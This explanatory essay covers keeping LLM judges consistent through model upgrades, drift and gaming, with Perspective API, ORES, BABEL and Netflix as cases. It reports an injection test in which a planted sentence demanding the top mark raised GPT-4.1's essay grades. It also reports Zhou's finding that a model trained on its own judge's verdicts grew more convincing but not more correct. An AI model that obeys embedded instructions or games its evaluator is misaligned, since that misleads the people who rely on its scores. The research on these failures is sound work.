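| | A | B | C | Published | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 | 6 | 8 | C | |
| New model, moved origin | 5.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | B and C | Calibrate |
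| New model, changed order | 4 | 8 | 6 | B | Rescore |
| New model, lost resolution | 7 | 7 | 7 | A, B and C | Withhold |

When the scale's origin moves, all the scores rise or fall by the same amount. If they rise by 1.5, the site can restore the old verdicts by adding 1.5 to the cut-off.

Moving the cut-off can't fix a changed order, because any cut-off low enough to admit C also admits B. The average score is still 6, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem. Old and new scores are no longer comparable, so the site has to either keep the old model or rescore every story whose old score it still uses, such as those waiting for publication. Rescoring makes the scores consistent, but the editor has to read B and C to find out which order is better.

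A model that has lost *resolution* gives good and bad stories the same score. No adjustment can separate them, so the site should not deploy the new model.

Zhang and Yang describe all three changes with one formula. The score that a model gives a text *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*)

where *z*(*x*) is a list of the model's assessments of the text on separate criteria, *w* holds the weight of each criterion, *b* is a constant, and *g* turns the total into a score. A different *b* moves the origin, and different weights change the order. If *g* becomes nearly flat, very different totals produce the same score.

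Suppose the old model gave plot and style equal weight. One story has 8 for plot and 4 for style, another has 4 and 8, and both score 6 overall. If the new model gives style three-quarters of the weight, they score 5 and 7. No table could convert the old scores into the new ones, because it would have to turn a 6 into both a 5 and a 7.

### What changed in three upgrades

Zhang and Yang's study used 348 research proposals drawn from submissions to machine-learning conferences, which human reviewers had already scored. Forty-eight of the proposals formed an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items with known labels for comparing scoring models. It contained 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The researchers had the old and new versions of three open models score proposals under the same instructions. Anyone can download these models, so the researchers could be sure that each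 version stayed the same throughout. Including later checks on commercial models, the study made 14,882 model requests.

The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one, by 0.31 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.33 on a larger pool. Most of the difference was a uniform upward shift in scores. If a site's scores follow a bell curve and its old model passed 30% of submissions, a shift of 0.33 standard deviations would raise that to about 42% at the same cutoff, or 120,000 extra stories in every million.

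On average, the new Gemma was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter on the pool than the old one, which could be chance. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest. This was probably an improvement, because the new Gemma came closest of the six models to the reviewers' scores for soundness, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. A new model can therefore make the old scores unusable even if it is more accurate.

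The new Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, and switching to it from the old version changed 59% of the top 30%. At least three-quarters of any top 30% must then be tied proposals, so the selection depends mainly on how a program breaks ties. The upgrade didn't cause all of the turnover, because 38% of the old Mistral's top 30% changed when it scored the pool a second time. After allowing for how much each model's selection varied anyway, Zhang and Yang attribute 14 percentage points of turnover to the change of version for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

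The new Mistral could still find faults but had trouble turning its assessment into a number. When asked only to list defects, it listed slightly more for flawed anchors than for sound ones, which the old version had failed to do. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the spread in its scores. Its scores didn't bunch together at all when it reviewed computer code, so a site that had tested it only on code would have missed the bunching in its proposal scores.

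Newer models may score proposals differently from older versions because they know more about the proposals' subjects. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma identical facts about each proposal. The facts narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is consistent with no effect. Statements that contained nothing specific to the proposal narrowed it slightly more. The new models evidently differed from the old ones in how they turned the same information into a score. But the facts covered only about 5% of the faults that reviewers had found, so facts chosen by an expert might work better.

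### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on an anchor set before it makes any real decisions, which takes about 200 calls. The audit has three steps:

1. See whether the new judge gives more than half of the anchors the same score, or scores sound and flawed anchors less than 0.3 standard deviations apart. If so, withhold it.
2. Score the anchors more than once with each version. If the two versions' rankings agree with each other less than each version agrees with itself, rescore or keep the old judge.
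3. Count the anchors that move across the cut-off. If more than 10% do, calibrate.

The researchers tried the audit on two pairs of commercial models and found that a new judge can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the cut-off, so the researchers recommended calibrating. DeepSeek's Pro model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its Flash model. Neither new judge had lost resolution.

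A small anchor set can give a wrong estimate of the size of a change. On 220 other proposals, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter, and 33% of the verdicts changed. Calibrating on the anchors reduced that to 19%. With Gemma, the anchors made the average change look bigger than it was. Zhang and Yang suggest that about 24 anchors are enough for a healthy judge if they include both sound and flawed items, and that a borderline result needs a larger test.

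The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing some of the data. The second step is also harder to apply than it looks. The rankings from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differed more from each other than either model's rankings did between repeated runs, so the audit as written requires rescoring, although Zhang and Yang recommended calibration. Qwen's rankings had also changed by more than their ordinary variation. Real upgrades seem to mix the kinds of change. Calibration may be good enough if the essay site accepts every story above a cut-off. It won't help if the site publishes the ten best stories each week, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the same ten at the top.

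Switching to a different model family is usually more disruptive. When Zhang and Yang compared judges from different families, 40% to 77% of the items in the top 30% changed.

### The history of Perspective API

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017, when publishers needed help with abusive comments and new laws were pressing platforms to remove illegal ones. It was free and fast, and eventually covered 18 languages. Researchers adopted it too. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter the models' training text.

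Jigsaw announced new versions of the model in an online group, but warned that it couldn't announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of updates on *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of about 100,000 sentences for testing language models. Its makers had used Perspective to choose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the sentences in February 2023, only about 5,200 were still in the top quarter. Rescoring the sentences' openings, which researchers use as prompts, produced the 49% fall in toxic labels mentioned earlier, although the paper's counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

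Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The old model scored a harmless sentence about arthropods at 0.84 and one about an Indonesian football club called Semen Padang at 0.87, while the new model scored them at 0.11 and 0.01. The new model also caught obscene words that the old one had missed. But even a better model causes problems when people compare its scores with older ones.

This happened to HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models, partly by how toxic their output was. Its organisers scored each model's output when they added the model, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output in April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old. The results changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its output was the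 same.

Research on making models less toxic had the same problem. One method's published worst-case toxicity was 33.2%, but it fell to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective a few months later. A researcher who compared a new method's scores with the published figure could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement over the older method.

Perspective also gave German text higher scores than text in other languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. With a cut-off of 0.7, a moderator would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English. Translation can soften insults, so they also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, with similar results. They found the bias in Wikipedia summaries as well.

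More than 10% of the German tweets had one of ten exact scores, which suggests a fault in the model. Jigsaw offered no earlier versions, so nobody outside the company could check whether an update had introduced the fault.

Hartmann and colleagues describe other problems with depending on one company's standard. Some researchers used the toxicity score to measure things it didn't represent, such as political incivility. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score against human labels was at most 0.33. Developers used Perspective both to remove toxic text from training data and to grade the models they trained on the rest. Perspective wrongly flagged a lot of African American English, so filtering with it removed much of that dialect from the training data. The grading couldn't reveal the loss because it relied on the same scores. The essay site would make a similar mistake if it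 used one LLM both to reject stories and to check the rejections.

According to Perspective API's closure notice, demand for standalone tools of this kind has fallen, and Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another. After December 31, 2026, nobody will be able to score a new text with Perspective or check an old result. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can at least compare future tools with it. They also point out that Jigsaw was unusually open in documenting its model's faults, and that closed competing models may be no better.

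On the support forum for Discourse, a program for running online discussions, one user noticed Perspective's closure only while switching off the plug-in that connected to it. Another user suggested general-purpose LLMs as a replacement. A forum that switches to an LLM will also need a new cut-off.

### Making the replacement

The essay site should ask its supplier for an exact version of a model, which engineers call *pinning*. Some model names always refer to the newest version. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, has a model name ending in "latest", and Hartmann and colleagues warn that the model behind it may change.

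Pinning a commercial model only works for a while, because the supplier may change how it runs the model and will probably withdraw it eventually. Under one version of Databricks' *Foundation Model APIs model maintenance policy*, the company retired a chat model three months after telling customers. A site that downloads an open model can keep the same files for as long as it likes. In either case, the site should also keep the rubric's wording and settings such as temperature constant, since rewording alone changed the new Mistral's scores considerably. It should still consider updates, because an unchanged model will keep making the same mistakes.

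For every story, the site should keep the text, the score, the judge's written reason, the date, the cut-off and the model version. Pozzobon and colleagues could measure the changes in Perspective only because other researchers had published their texts and scores. They recommend recording the date of scoring and rescoring old text before comparing it with new text.

Before switching, the site can score a month's submissions with both models while still using the old one to decide what to publish. The editor then needs to read only the stories on which the models disagree, because switching won't affect the others. The site should also run the repeat test on the old model, for comparison.

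Suppose the site receives 80,000 stories that month. The editor reads 100 from each of the two groups below, without knowing which model accepted them, and the site scales up the results.

| | Stories | Share the editor likes | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old model accepts | 2,000 | 40% | 800 | 1,200 |
| Only the new model accepts | 3,000 | 55% | 1,650 | 1,350 |

Switching would add about 850 good stories a month and 150 poor ones. With samples of this size, each figure could be off by about 350 either way. If losing a good story is four times as bad as publishing a poor one, the switch is worthwhile. The site should check the results separately for poems, stories in dialect and other kinds of writing that matter to it, because a good overall result could hide a fault like Perspective's with German. The site can keep the anchor set to check the new model later.

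Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, handled changes of this kind more openly than Jigsaw did. Its ORES service scored edits to Wikipedia so that volunteers could find the damaging ones. *New models coming to ORES* (2016) gave the new models' version numbers, warned that some scores might shift and told users where to find suitable cut-offs. *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* (2017) gave about a month's notice of a change to how ORES reported information about its models. Developers could try the old and new systems side by side, and Wikimedia planned to contact those whose tools depended on ORES.

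The new system also let a tool look up a cut-off by its purpose, such as catching 90% of damaging edits. In the announcement's examples, the cut-off for this purpose was 0.148 in the old system and 0.093 in the new one. A tool that looked up the cut-off could adjust automatically, while one with 0.148 written into its code would have kept using the old number.

The essay site should likewise tell writers when it will switch and what it expects to change. In the example above, it would publish about 1,000 more stories a month, and some writers might want to resubmit stories that the old model had just rejected.

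## Changes in the material, the writers and the raters

Even if the essay site never replaces its scoring model, rewrites its rubric or moves its cut-off, the stories it publishes and the number of mistakes it makes can change over the years. New kinds of story arrive, writers learn what gets through, and the people who label stories become stricter or more lenient. *Drift* is any unintended change over time in what a filter accepts.

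### New kinds of story

The mix of submissions and what counts as good can change independently. The first is a change in *P*(*x*), the share of submissions that are of kind *x*, and the second is a change in *P*(good | *x*), the share of that kind that meet the editor's standard.

Suppose the filter agrees with the editor on 92% of prose stories and 70% of poems. If poems make up 10% of submissions, it agrees with the editor on about 90% of all submissions. If their share rises to 40%, overall agreement falls to 83%, although the filter judges each kind as well as before. A fall in overall agreement without a fall within any one kind is a sign that the mix has changed.

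Suppose the editor enjoyed the first few stories whose narrator turns out to be dead, but is tired of them by the fiftieth. The submissions have barely changed, so tracking their lengths and subjects won't reveal the change in the editor's taste. It shows up when the filter and the editor agree less often about these stories, and when the editor rereads ones accepted earlier and rejects them.

Sometimes a new kind of submission arrives that the editor has not yet formed an opinion about. If people start sending in stories told as group chats, the rubric's "no padding" criterion might penalise every "ok" and "haha", though these may be what makes the chat believable. An LLM judge will still score such a story, usually with no warning that the rubric wasn't written for it. The site can recognise the problem by looking for a cluster of submissions that are unlike the older ones and on which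 raters using the same rubric disagree more than usual. The pass rate is a poor guide, because a drop from 30% to 20% could mean either that the filter is mishandling a new genre or that people are sending in worse stories.

### When writers learn what passes

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Review Arcade* (2026) applies it to scientific papers. Once authors revise their papers to get better reviews from LLMs, the reviews may stop reflecting quality, even if they did at first.

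Automated essay scoring has the longest record of this problem. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, traces it to the method's origins in the 1960s. A computer couldn't tell whether a student had chosen an apt word, but it could count uncommon words, which students with better diction tend to use more often. The count was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality of interest. Perelman compares it to a house full of books, which suggests that the owner is well read even though anyone can buy books by the foot.

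The proxy works as long as uncommon words and good diction have the same cause, such as wide reading. A student who memorises a list of long words gets the higher count without the reading. Suppose a score is *q* + *e* + *g*, where *q* is quality, *e* is random error and *g* is whatever the writer gains by gaming the scorer. If the three are independent and *q* has a variance of 1, the correlation between score and quality is

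*r* = 1 / √(1 + Var(*e*) + Var(*g*))

With Var(*e*) = 0.5 and no gaming, *r* is 0.82. If some writers game the scorer much more than others, so that Var(*g*) = 1, *r* falls to 0.63. If all writers gamed it equally, *g* would be constant and the ranking would be the same as with no gaming, but more poor stories would pass a fixed cut-off.

In 2014, Perelman and three students built the BABEL Generator to test how far this could go. It takes up to three keywords and produces a nonsense essay full of long, rare words. Perelman paid to submit 38 of these essays to a practice site for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. The site used e-rater, the scoring program of the Educational Testing Service (ETS). Sixteen of the essays got the top score of 6, including one with the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Length clearly helped, because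 14 of the 16 had 950 to 999 words.

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) gave ETS's reply in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays and confirmed that e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A newer version of e-rater scored them somewhat lower, but still much higher than they deserved. They then trained a classifier to recognise BABEL essays, and it made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. It flagged fewer than a hundred of 434,656 real exam essays, and human raters had given nearly all of those the lowest score or found them impossible to score.

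Perelman objects that this solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can still memorise rare words and pad their essays. Cahill and colleagues accept that essays with only some nonsense would be harder to catch. But they cite an experiment in which replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones left 80% to 90% of e-rater's scores unchanged. Perelman answers that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

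There is some evidence that real students game automated scoring. Perelman quotes a 2012 study in which ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did, on average. They suggested that one reason might be coaching schools that have students memorise long passages. In important exams, ETS sends an essay to another person when e-rater's score is far above a human rater's. The essay site lacks this protection because nobody reads most of its submissions.

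A scorer that does well on honest work can still be easy to game. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) describes one with an F1 score of 0.98 on real exam answers. The scorer accepted 6%, 19% and 44% of the fake answers from three gaming strategies. The most successful strategy was to list as many plausible answers as possible.

### Writing for an LLM judge

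Writers can use an LLM to raise the scores they get from an LLM judge. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) had LLMs rewrite 60 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, which raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. It describes the new material in the rewrites as mostly made up, such as interpretations that the results didn't support. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) tested 100 papers and found AI reviewers highly vulnerable to superficial rewording of the abstract alone.

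Some writers will benefit without trying to game the filter. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers accepted 78% of LLM-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. These figures alone don't prove a bias, since the LLM-written papers could have been better. But a site that saw such a gap should have its editor read both kinds without knowing which is which.

A cruder trick is to write instructions to the judge into the text. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) took 100 school essays and added a sentence to each demanding the top mark. With a simple prompt and no protection against this, GPT-4.1 gave every essay a higher mark, though most gains were small.

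Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of training a model to please a judge over several rounds. A small Qwen model answered school maths questions, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its verdicts. Zhou had it answer without showing its working, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers also became more convincing to other companies' models. A panel of three judges, all of which had to agree, accepted 44% of them before training and 55% afterwards.

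Zhou's formula for the gap between acceptance and accuracy also applies to the essay site. If *g* is now the share of submissions that are good,

pass rate − *g* = (1 − *g*) × (false pass rate) − *g* × (false rejection rate)

The gap can't exceed 1 − *g*, the share of poor submissions. Gaming can therefore do the most damage at a site where most submissions are poor. When Zhou's model wrote out its working and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only about 9 percentage points.

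Zhou cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1% by making it commit to its own answer first. That won't work for the essay site, because a story has no correct answer to work out. The same inflation occurred without any training when Zhou generated several answers and kept the one the judge rated highest. A writer does much the same by asking a chatbot for twenty versions of a story, having a similar model rank them and submitting the top one.

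Rising scores are a sign of gaming if the editor reads a random sample of accepted stories without their scores and finds them no better than before. Another sign is that many texts share the same pattern. Perelman mentions that readers at Brooklyn College once found a batch of papers that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. A model that scores each text separately can't detect such a pattern.

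Writers can adapt to a filter without gaming it. If they cut padding because they hear that the site rejects it, their scores and their stories both improve.

### When raters see fewer poor stories

The site's raters may also change, and the filter itself can cause this. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, half of the dots always came from the blue end of the range. For the others, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group were calling in-between dots blue that they would earlier have called not blue. The first group's answers hardly changed.

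The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when the share of blue dots dropped suddenly. It also persisted when they asked people to be consistent and offered $10 to each of the five most consistent, though the bonus seems to have weakened it. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

The last experiment is closest to the essay site's situation. Eighty-four students played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed studies. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching.

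A good filter changes what raters see by about as much. In the earlier example with 10 million items, 30% were poor before filtering, but only about 4% of those that passed were. Raters who read only the stories that pass may start to call mediocre ones poor. If the site trains a new filter on their labels, that filter will be stricter, and the raters will see even fewer poor stories. They may never complain less, so the site may not realise that its first filter worked. Raters who read only the rejected stories might become more lenient.

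But the evidence for this effect is mixed. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with 51 people and found the same widening when participants got no feedback. When participants learned the correct answer after every dot, the effect reversed, and they called fewer dots blue as blue became rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from studies in which people search for a target, such as a weapon in luggage. People became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, especially if they got feedback after each search. That effect may be exaggerated, because the smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

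Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, had novices and medical professionals look for abnormal blood cells. Neither group widened its definition of "abnormal" when abnormal cells became rarer. The paper describes this widening effect as weaker and less consistent than the tendency to miss rare things, but reliable when people get no feedback, don't know how common the targets are and have no clear standard to apply. Most people who rate stories work under roughly these conditions.

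Whether people widen a category may depend on how an item compares with the others they have seen. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) discusses a later study by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare items also became more extreme. So a rater who still sees an occasional terrible story may be less likely to start judging mediocre ones more harshly. Albrecht and Spektor also note that people widen the category when judging women's body size but apparently not men's, which suggests that the effect also depends on what is being judged. None of these experiments used stories, so the site can't assume that its raters will become stricter.

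Having the raters regrade some old stories, as in the self-agreement test, would show whether their standards have changed. If they give the old stories the same verdicts but reject more of the new ones, the new ones are probably worse.

Raters can also change their tools. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis which found that reviewers for a machine-learning conference had used AI for at least 15.8% of their reviews. Those reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than other people's reviews of the same papers. If the essay site's raters start consulting a chatbot, the site will be copying the chatbot's judgements as well as theirs.

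### When a filter learns from its own choices

Suppose the editor likes good stories in every style, from very plain (0) to very ornate (100), and the first reference set covers the whole range evenly. As a precaution, the filter accepts only stories whose style falls within the middle 80% of its reference set. Each year, the site replaces the reference set with the good stories it has just published. New submissions stay as varied as before.

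| Round | Styles in the reference set | Styles the filter accepts | Share of good stories published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 10 to 90 | 80% |
| 2 | 10 to 90 | 18 to 82 | 64% |
| 3 | 18 to 82 | 24 to 76 | 51% |

After three rounds, the site rejects nearly half of the good stories, although the editor's taste hasn't changed. The usual test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the filter accepts 80% of its reference set every time. The editor could notice it by seeing that published stories become more alike, and by finding more and more stories they like in random samples of rejected ones. If the site had chosen each new reference set from a random sample of all submissions, the filter would have kept accepting styles from 10 to 90.

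Real filters may narrow faster or slower than this. Writers who imitate what the site publishes would speed up the narrowing, and those who use chatbots might too. In the experiment with 60 conference papers, the average similarity between papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after LLMs rewrote them.

Retraining can also make a filter more lenient. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on examples in which one category became rare. Unlike the people in the dot experiments, the network favoured the common category, and in a test it recognised only 61% of the rare items. A classifier that separates good stories from poor ones might therefore miss more of the poor ones if it is trained mostly on stories that an earlier filter accepted.

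### Error or growth

Levari and colleagues think some shifts in a concept are reasonable and others are mistakes. For example, a shopper should start to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer shouldn't start to count jaywalking as assault when violent crime becomes rare. Big Think reports that Gilbert considers shifts in a concept helpful in an emergency room, where staff might reasonably treat a sprained wrist sooner on a quiet night than after a train crash.

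The essay site makes both kinds of judgement. Like the shopper, it compares what is available when it picks the ten best stories of the week. It also tells writers when a story is badly written, and that verdict shouldn't depend on what else arrived that week.

The case for treating drift as an error is strongest when its cause has nothing to do with the stories. A rater who has seen few poor stories lately may judge mediocre ones more harshly without having found any new fault in them. Two writers with equally good stories would then get different verdicts, and neither could have known why. Gaming and self-narrowing are errors for a similar reason, because they move the filter's verdicts away from the editor's taste when that taste hasn't changed.

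But taste can also improve, and a frozen filter would keep the site from benefiting. The editor may learn to enjoy plotless stories after reading several good ones, much as Hume's critics could give up a rule because readers enjoyed Ariosto. People who write rubrics likewise revise their criteria as they grade. If the site had fixed its standard before the first good group-chat story arrived, it might have rejected the whole genre. Leaving the filter alone therefore also favours one taste, the one the editor had when the site built it.

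One way to separate growth from error is to show the editor the old and new verdicts on the same stories and ask which are better, and why. If the editor cites something in the story, such as a joke they missed the first time, that supports the change. If the verdict depends on whether the story arrived in a pile of good stories or bad ones, the change is probably an error. The editor's approval isn't conclusive, because someone who has read only the filter's choices for three years may have come to prefer them. The editor should therefore also read some rejected stories before deciding.

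The filter has to stay the same until someone decides to change it, but the editor's taste can change freely in the meantime. Tastes seldom change by decision. Hume's reader doesn't choose to prefer Horace to Ovid at forty, and an editor who had to justify every new preference might never develop any. When the editor is ready to defend a new preference, the site can rewrite the rubric or choose a new reference set.

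## Monitoring a running filter and correcting it

Suppose the average score on the essay site falls from 0.58 in April to 0.52 in May. The site can't tell from the average whether the stories have got worse, perhaps because a school has started submitting its pupils' homework, or the supplier has made the judge stricter without telling anyone. If the stories are worse, the site should leave the cut-off alone and reject more of them, but if the judge is stricter, the same cut-off is now rejecting good stories.

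### Has the judge changed, or have the stories?

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) separates the two causes with an anchor set whose human labels never change. The judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor after every few new items. Worse submissions can't affect its scores for these old stories, so if the usual gap between those scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

This check has to run for as long as the filter does, which is a problem for ordinary statistical tests. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has that risk each time someone repeats it. When Li repeated a common test after each new anchor score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

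Li's own test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. Each anchor score multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ*d*

Here λ is the stake, which the gambler sets before seeing the score, and *d* is half the amount by which the judge's score, relative to the human label, has fallen below its usual level. If the judge hasn't changed, *d* averages zero and the bets are fair. The chance that the gambler ever reaches £100 is then at most 1%, however often anyone checks. If the judge became 0.2 points stricter on every anchor, on a scale from 0 to 1, a gambler with a stake of 1 would gain 10% each time and reach £100 after 49 anchors.

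Li's test uses ten imaginary gamblers, two for each of five criteria, with one betting that the judge has become stricter and the other that it has become more lenient. It raises an alarm when any gambler reaches £100, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%. A similar test checks the new items for a fall in quality. If the test on the anchors raises an alarm, the system attributes it to the judge. If only the test on the new items does, the system waits before attributing the alarm to those items, in case the anchor test is slower to react.

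Li tried this on chatbot answers, with 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five new items. The test detected the switch to a more lenient version of Gemini in all 60 runs. The system was unlikely to attribute this change to the answers, because a lenient judge raises scores and the other test looks only for falls. A harsher prompt was a better trial because it also made the new answers look worse. The system correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs when it waited for 300 items, but in only 91 when it waited for 50. It was less reliable when the answers really did get worse, detecting the decline in 41 of 60 runs.

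The method fails if it has too few anchors. In another trial, Li made the judge's scores artificially harsher and used 50 anchors, with one anchor score for every 20 new items. The system wrongly attributed the change in scores to the answers in 48 of 60 runs, because the misleading evidence from new items built up faster than the evidence from the anchors.

The essay site can rescore enough anchors to make this check practical. Li's test typically needed about 100 anchor scores to detect the lenient version and 74 for the harsh prompt. A site that receives 2,700 stories a day could rescore 100 anchors daily with less than 4% more scoring. A simpler check may be enough for large changes. Sunkavalli found that comparing the old and new scores for 20 essays would usually reveal four of five version changes. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays.

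If the anchors show that the judge hasn't changed, the site can estimate how much worse the stories are. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, use a formula that works for any filter with known error rates. If the filter catches a share *c* of poor stories and wrongly rejects a share *f* of good ones, and *p* is the share of submissions that are poor, then

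rejection rate = *f* + (*c* − *f*)*p*

With *c* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, a rise in the rejection rate from 13.5% to 22% means the share of poor stories has doubled, from 10% to 20%. This assumes the filter makes errors at the same rates on the new stories, so the editor still needs to label some of them.

Li's method pools all the anchors, so it may miss a judge that has become harsher only towards poems. When the judge and the stories change at the same time, the method reports only the change in the judge, so the site should check the stories again after fixing the judge.

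### Using a fixed model to check the raters

An unchanging model can also help detect a change in human judgement. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, studied reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference from 2018 to 2025. Papers whose abstracts had many long, non-technical words used to get higher scores. This association fell from 0.142 to −0.015, which could mean that either the reviewers or the papers had changed. To tell which, Zheng used a second set of reviews of the same papers, written by one family of LLMs in early 2025 with a single prompt. In the LLM reviews, the association hardly changed, from 0.080 to 0.082. The human reviewers had therefore probably stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary, perhaps because any author could now get it from a chatbot. This comparison assumes that changes in the papers would have moved both associations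 in the same direction.

The essay site could download an open model, never update it and have it score a sample of stories every month. The model doesn't have to be a good judge of quality, as long as it applies the same standard each time.

Without a fixed point of comparison, a change in the raters can look like progress. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers adjusted an LLM evaluator to match people's ratings of research ideas. People rated the AI ideas in the next round 0.29 points higher, but they also rated an unchanged idea 0.44 points higher than before. The apparent improvement disappeared once the researchers allowed for this shift.

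### The judge at Netflix

Kong and colleagues describe how a judge is developed and maintained, from the first guidelines to weekly checks. Netflix's explanations link a recommended title to one the viewer has already watched. For example, one compares a holiday romance to *My Secret Santa*.

Netflix's writing experts wrote guidelines that were both the raters' instructions and the first draft of the judge's rubric. The company then assembled about 900 labelled explanations. The experts wrote some to illustrate known faults, an LLM wrote others that were hard to label, and the rest came from the system that writes the real explanations. About 54% were failures, a far higher share than in the system's ordinary output, so that the judge had enough bad examples to learn from. The judge's accuracy on this collection therefore doesn't show how many bad explanations reach viewers.

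Every explanation must meet three criteria, and a separate judge checks each criterion. The raters gave a reason whenever they rejected an explanation, and Netflix used these reasons to tune the judges. One LLM compared each judge's reasons for rejection with the raters'. Another then revised the rubric to fix wrong verdicts and rejections that were right but for the wrong reason. When choosing between rubrics, Netflix gave catching bad explanations three times as much weight as passing good ones.

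Tuning on reasons caught more bad explanations than tuning on verdicts alone for two of the three criteria, though for one of those two it also rejected more good ones. The original rubric left little room for improvement on the third criterion.

The reasons matter because when a judge rejects an explanation, the LLM that wrote it uses the judge's reason to try again. Netflix drops the explanation after three unsuccessful retries. More than 75% passed within that limit. A wrong reason would lead the LLM, like a writer on the essay site, to change something that didn't need changing.

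During a trial, raters label about 300 fresh explanations a week. The sample includes explanations that passed on the first attempt, passed after revision or never passed, so the raters can find false rejections as well as false passes. It also includes extra explanations for new titles, where changes are likely to show up first. At least three people label each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct. The new labels are then added to the original collection.

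Netflix tested the system for five weeks on tens of millions of people. The explanations shifted viewing towards unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and raised the number of visits in which people found something to watch by 0.3%. The comparison group saw no explanations, so these results don't show how much the judge contributed.

### Netflix's alarm rule

Each week, Netflix measures how well the judge matches the majority verdict, and does the same for each rater. It raises an alarm if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. Here is how the rule would work in two invented weeks:

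| Raters' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest score allowed for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.86, 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 0.94, 0.84, 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

The raters' average is almost the same in both weeks, but a judge that scored 0.70 would set off an alarm only in the first. Netflix's reason for the flexible limit is that raters disagree more about hard explanations, and the judge shouldn't have to do better than people on those. But raters may also disagree because one of them is tired or the guidelines are vague. In those cases, the rule tolerates a worse judge when the human labels are least reliable. Three raters also give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could easily be half the estimate or several times larger. The essay site could add a fixed minimum, such as 0.75, and investigate its raters whenever they disagree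 unusually often.

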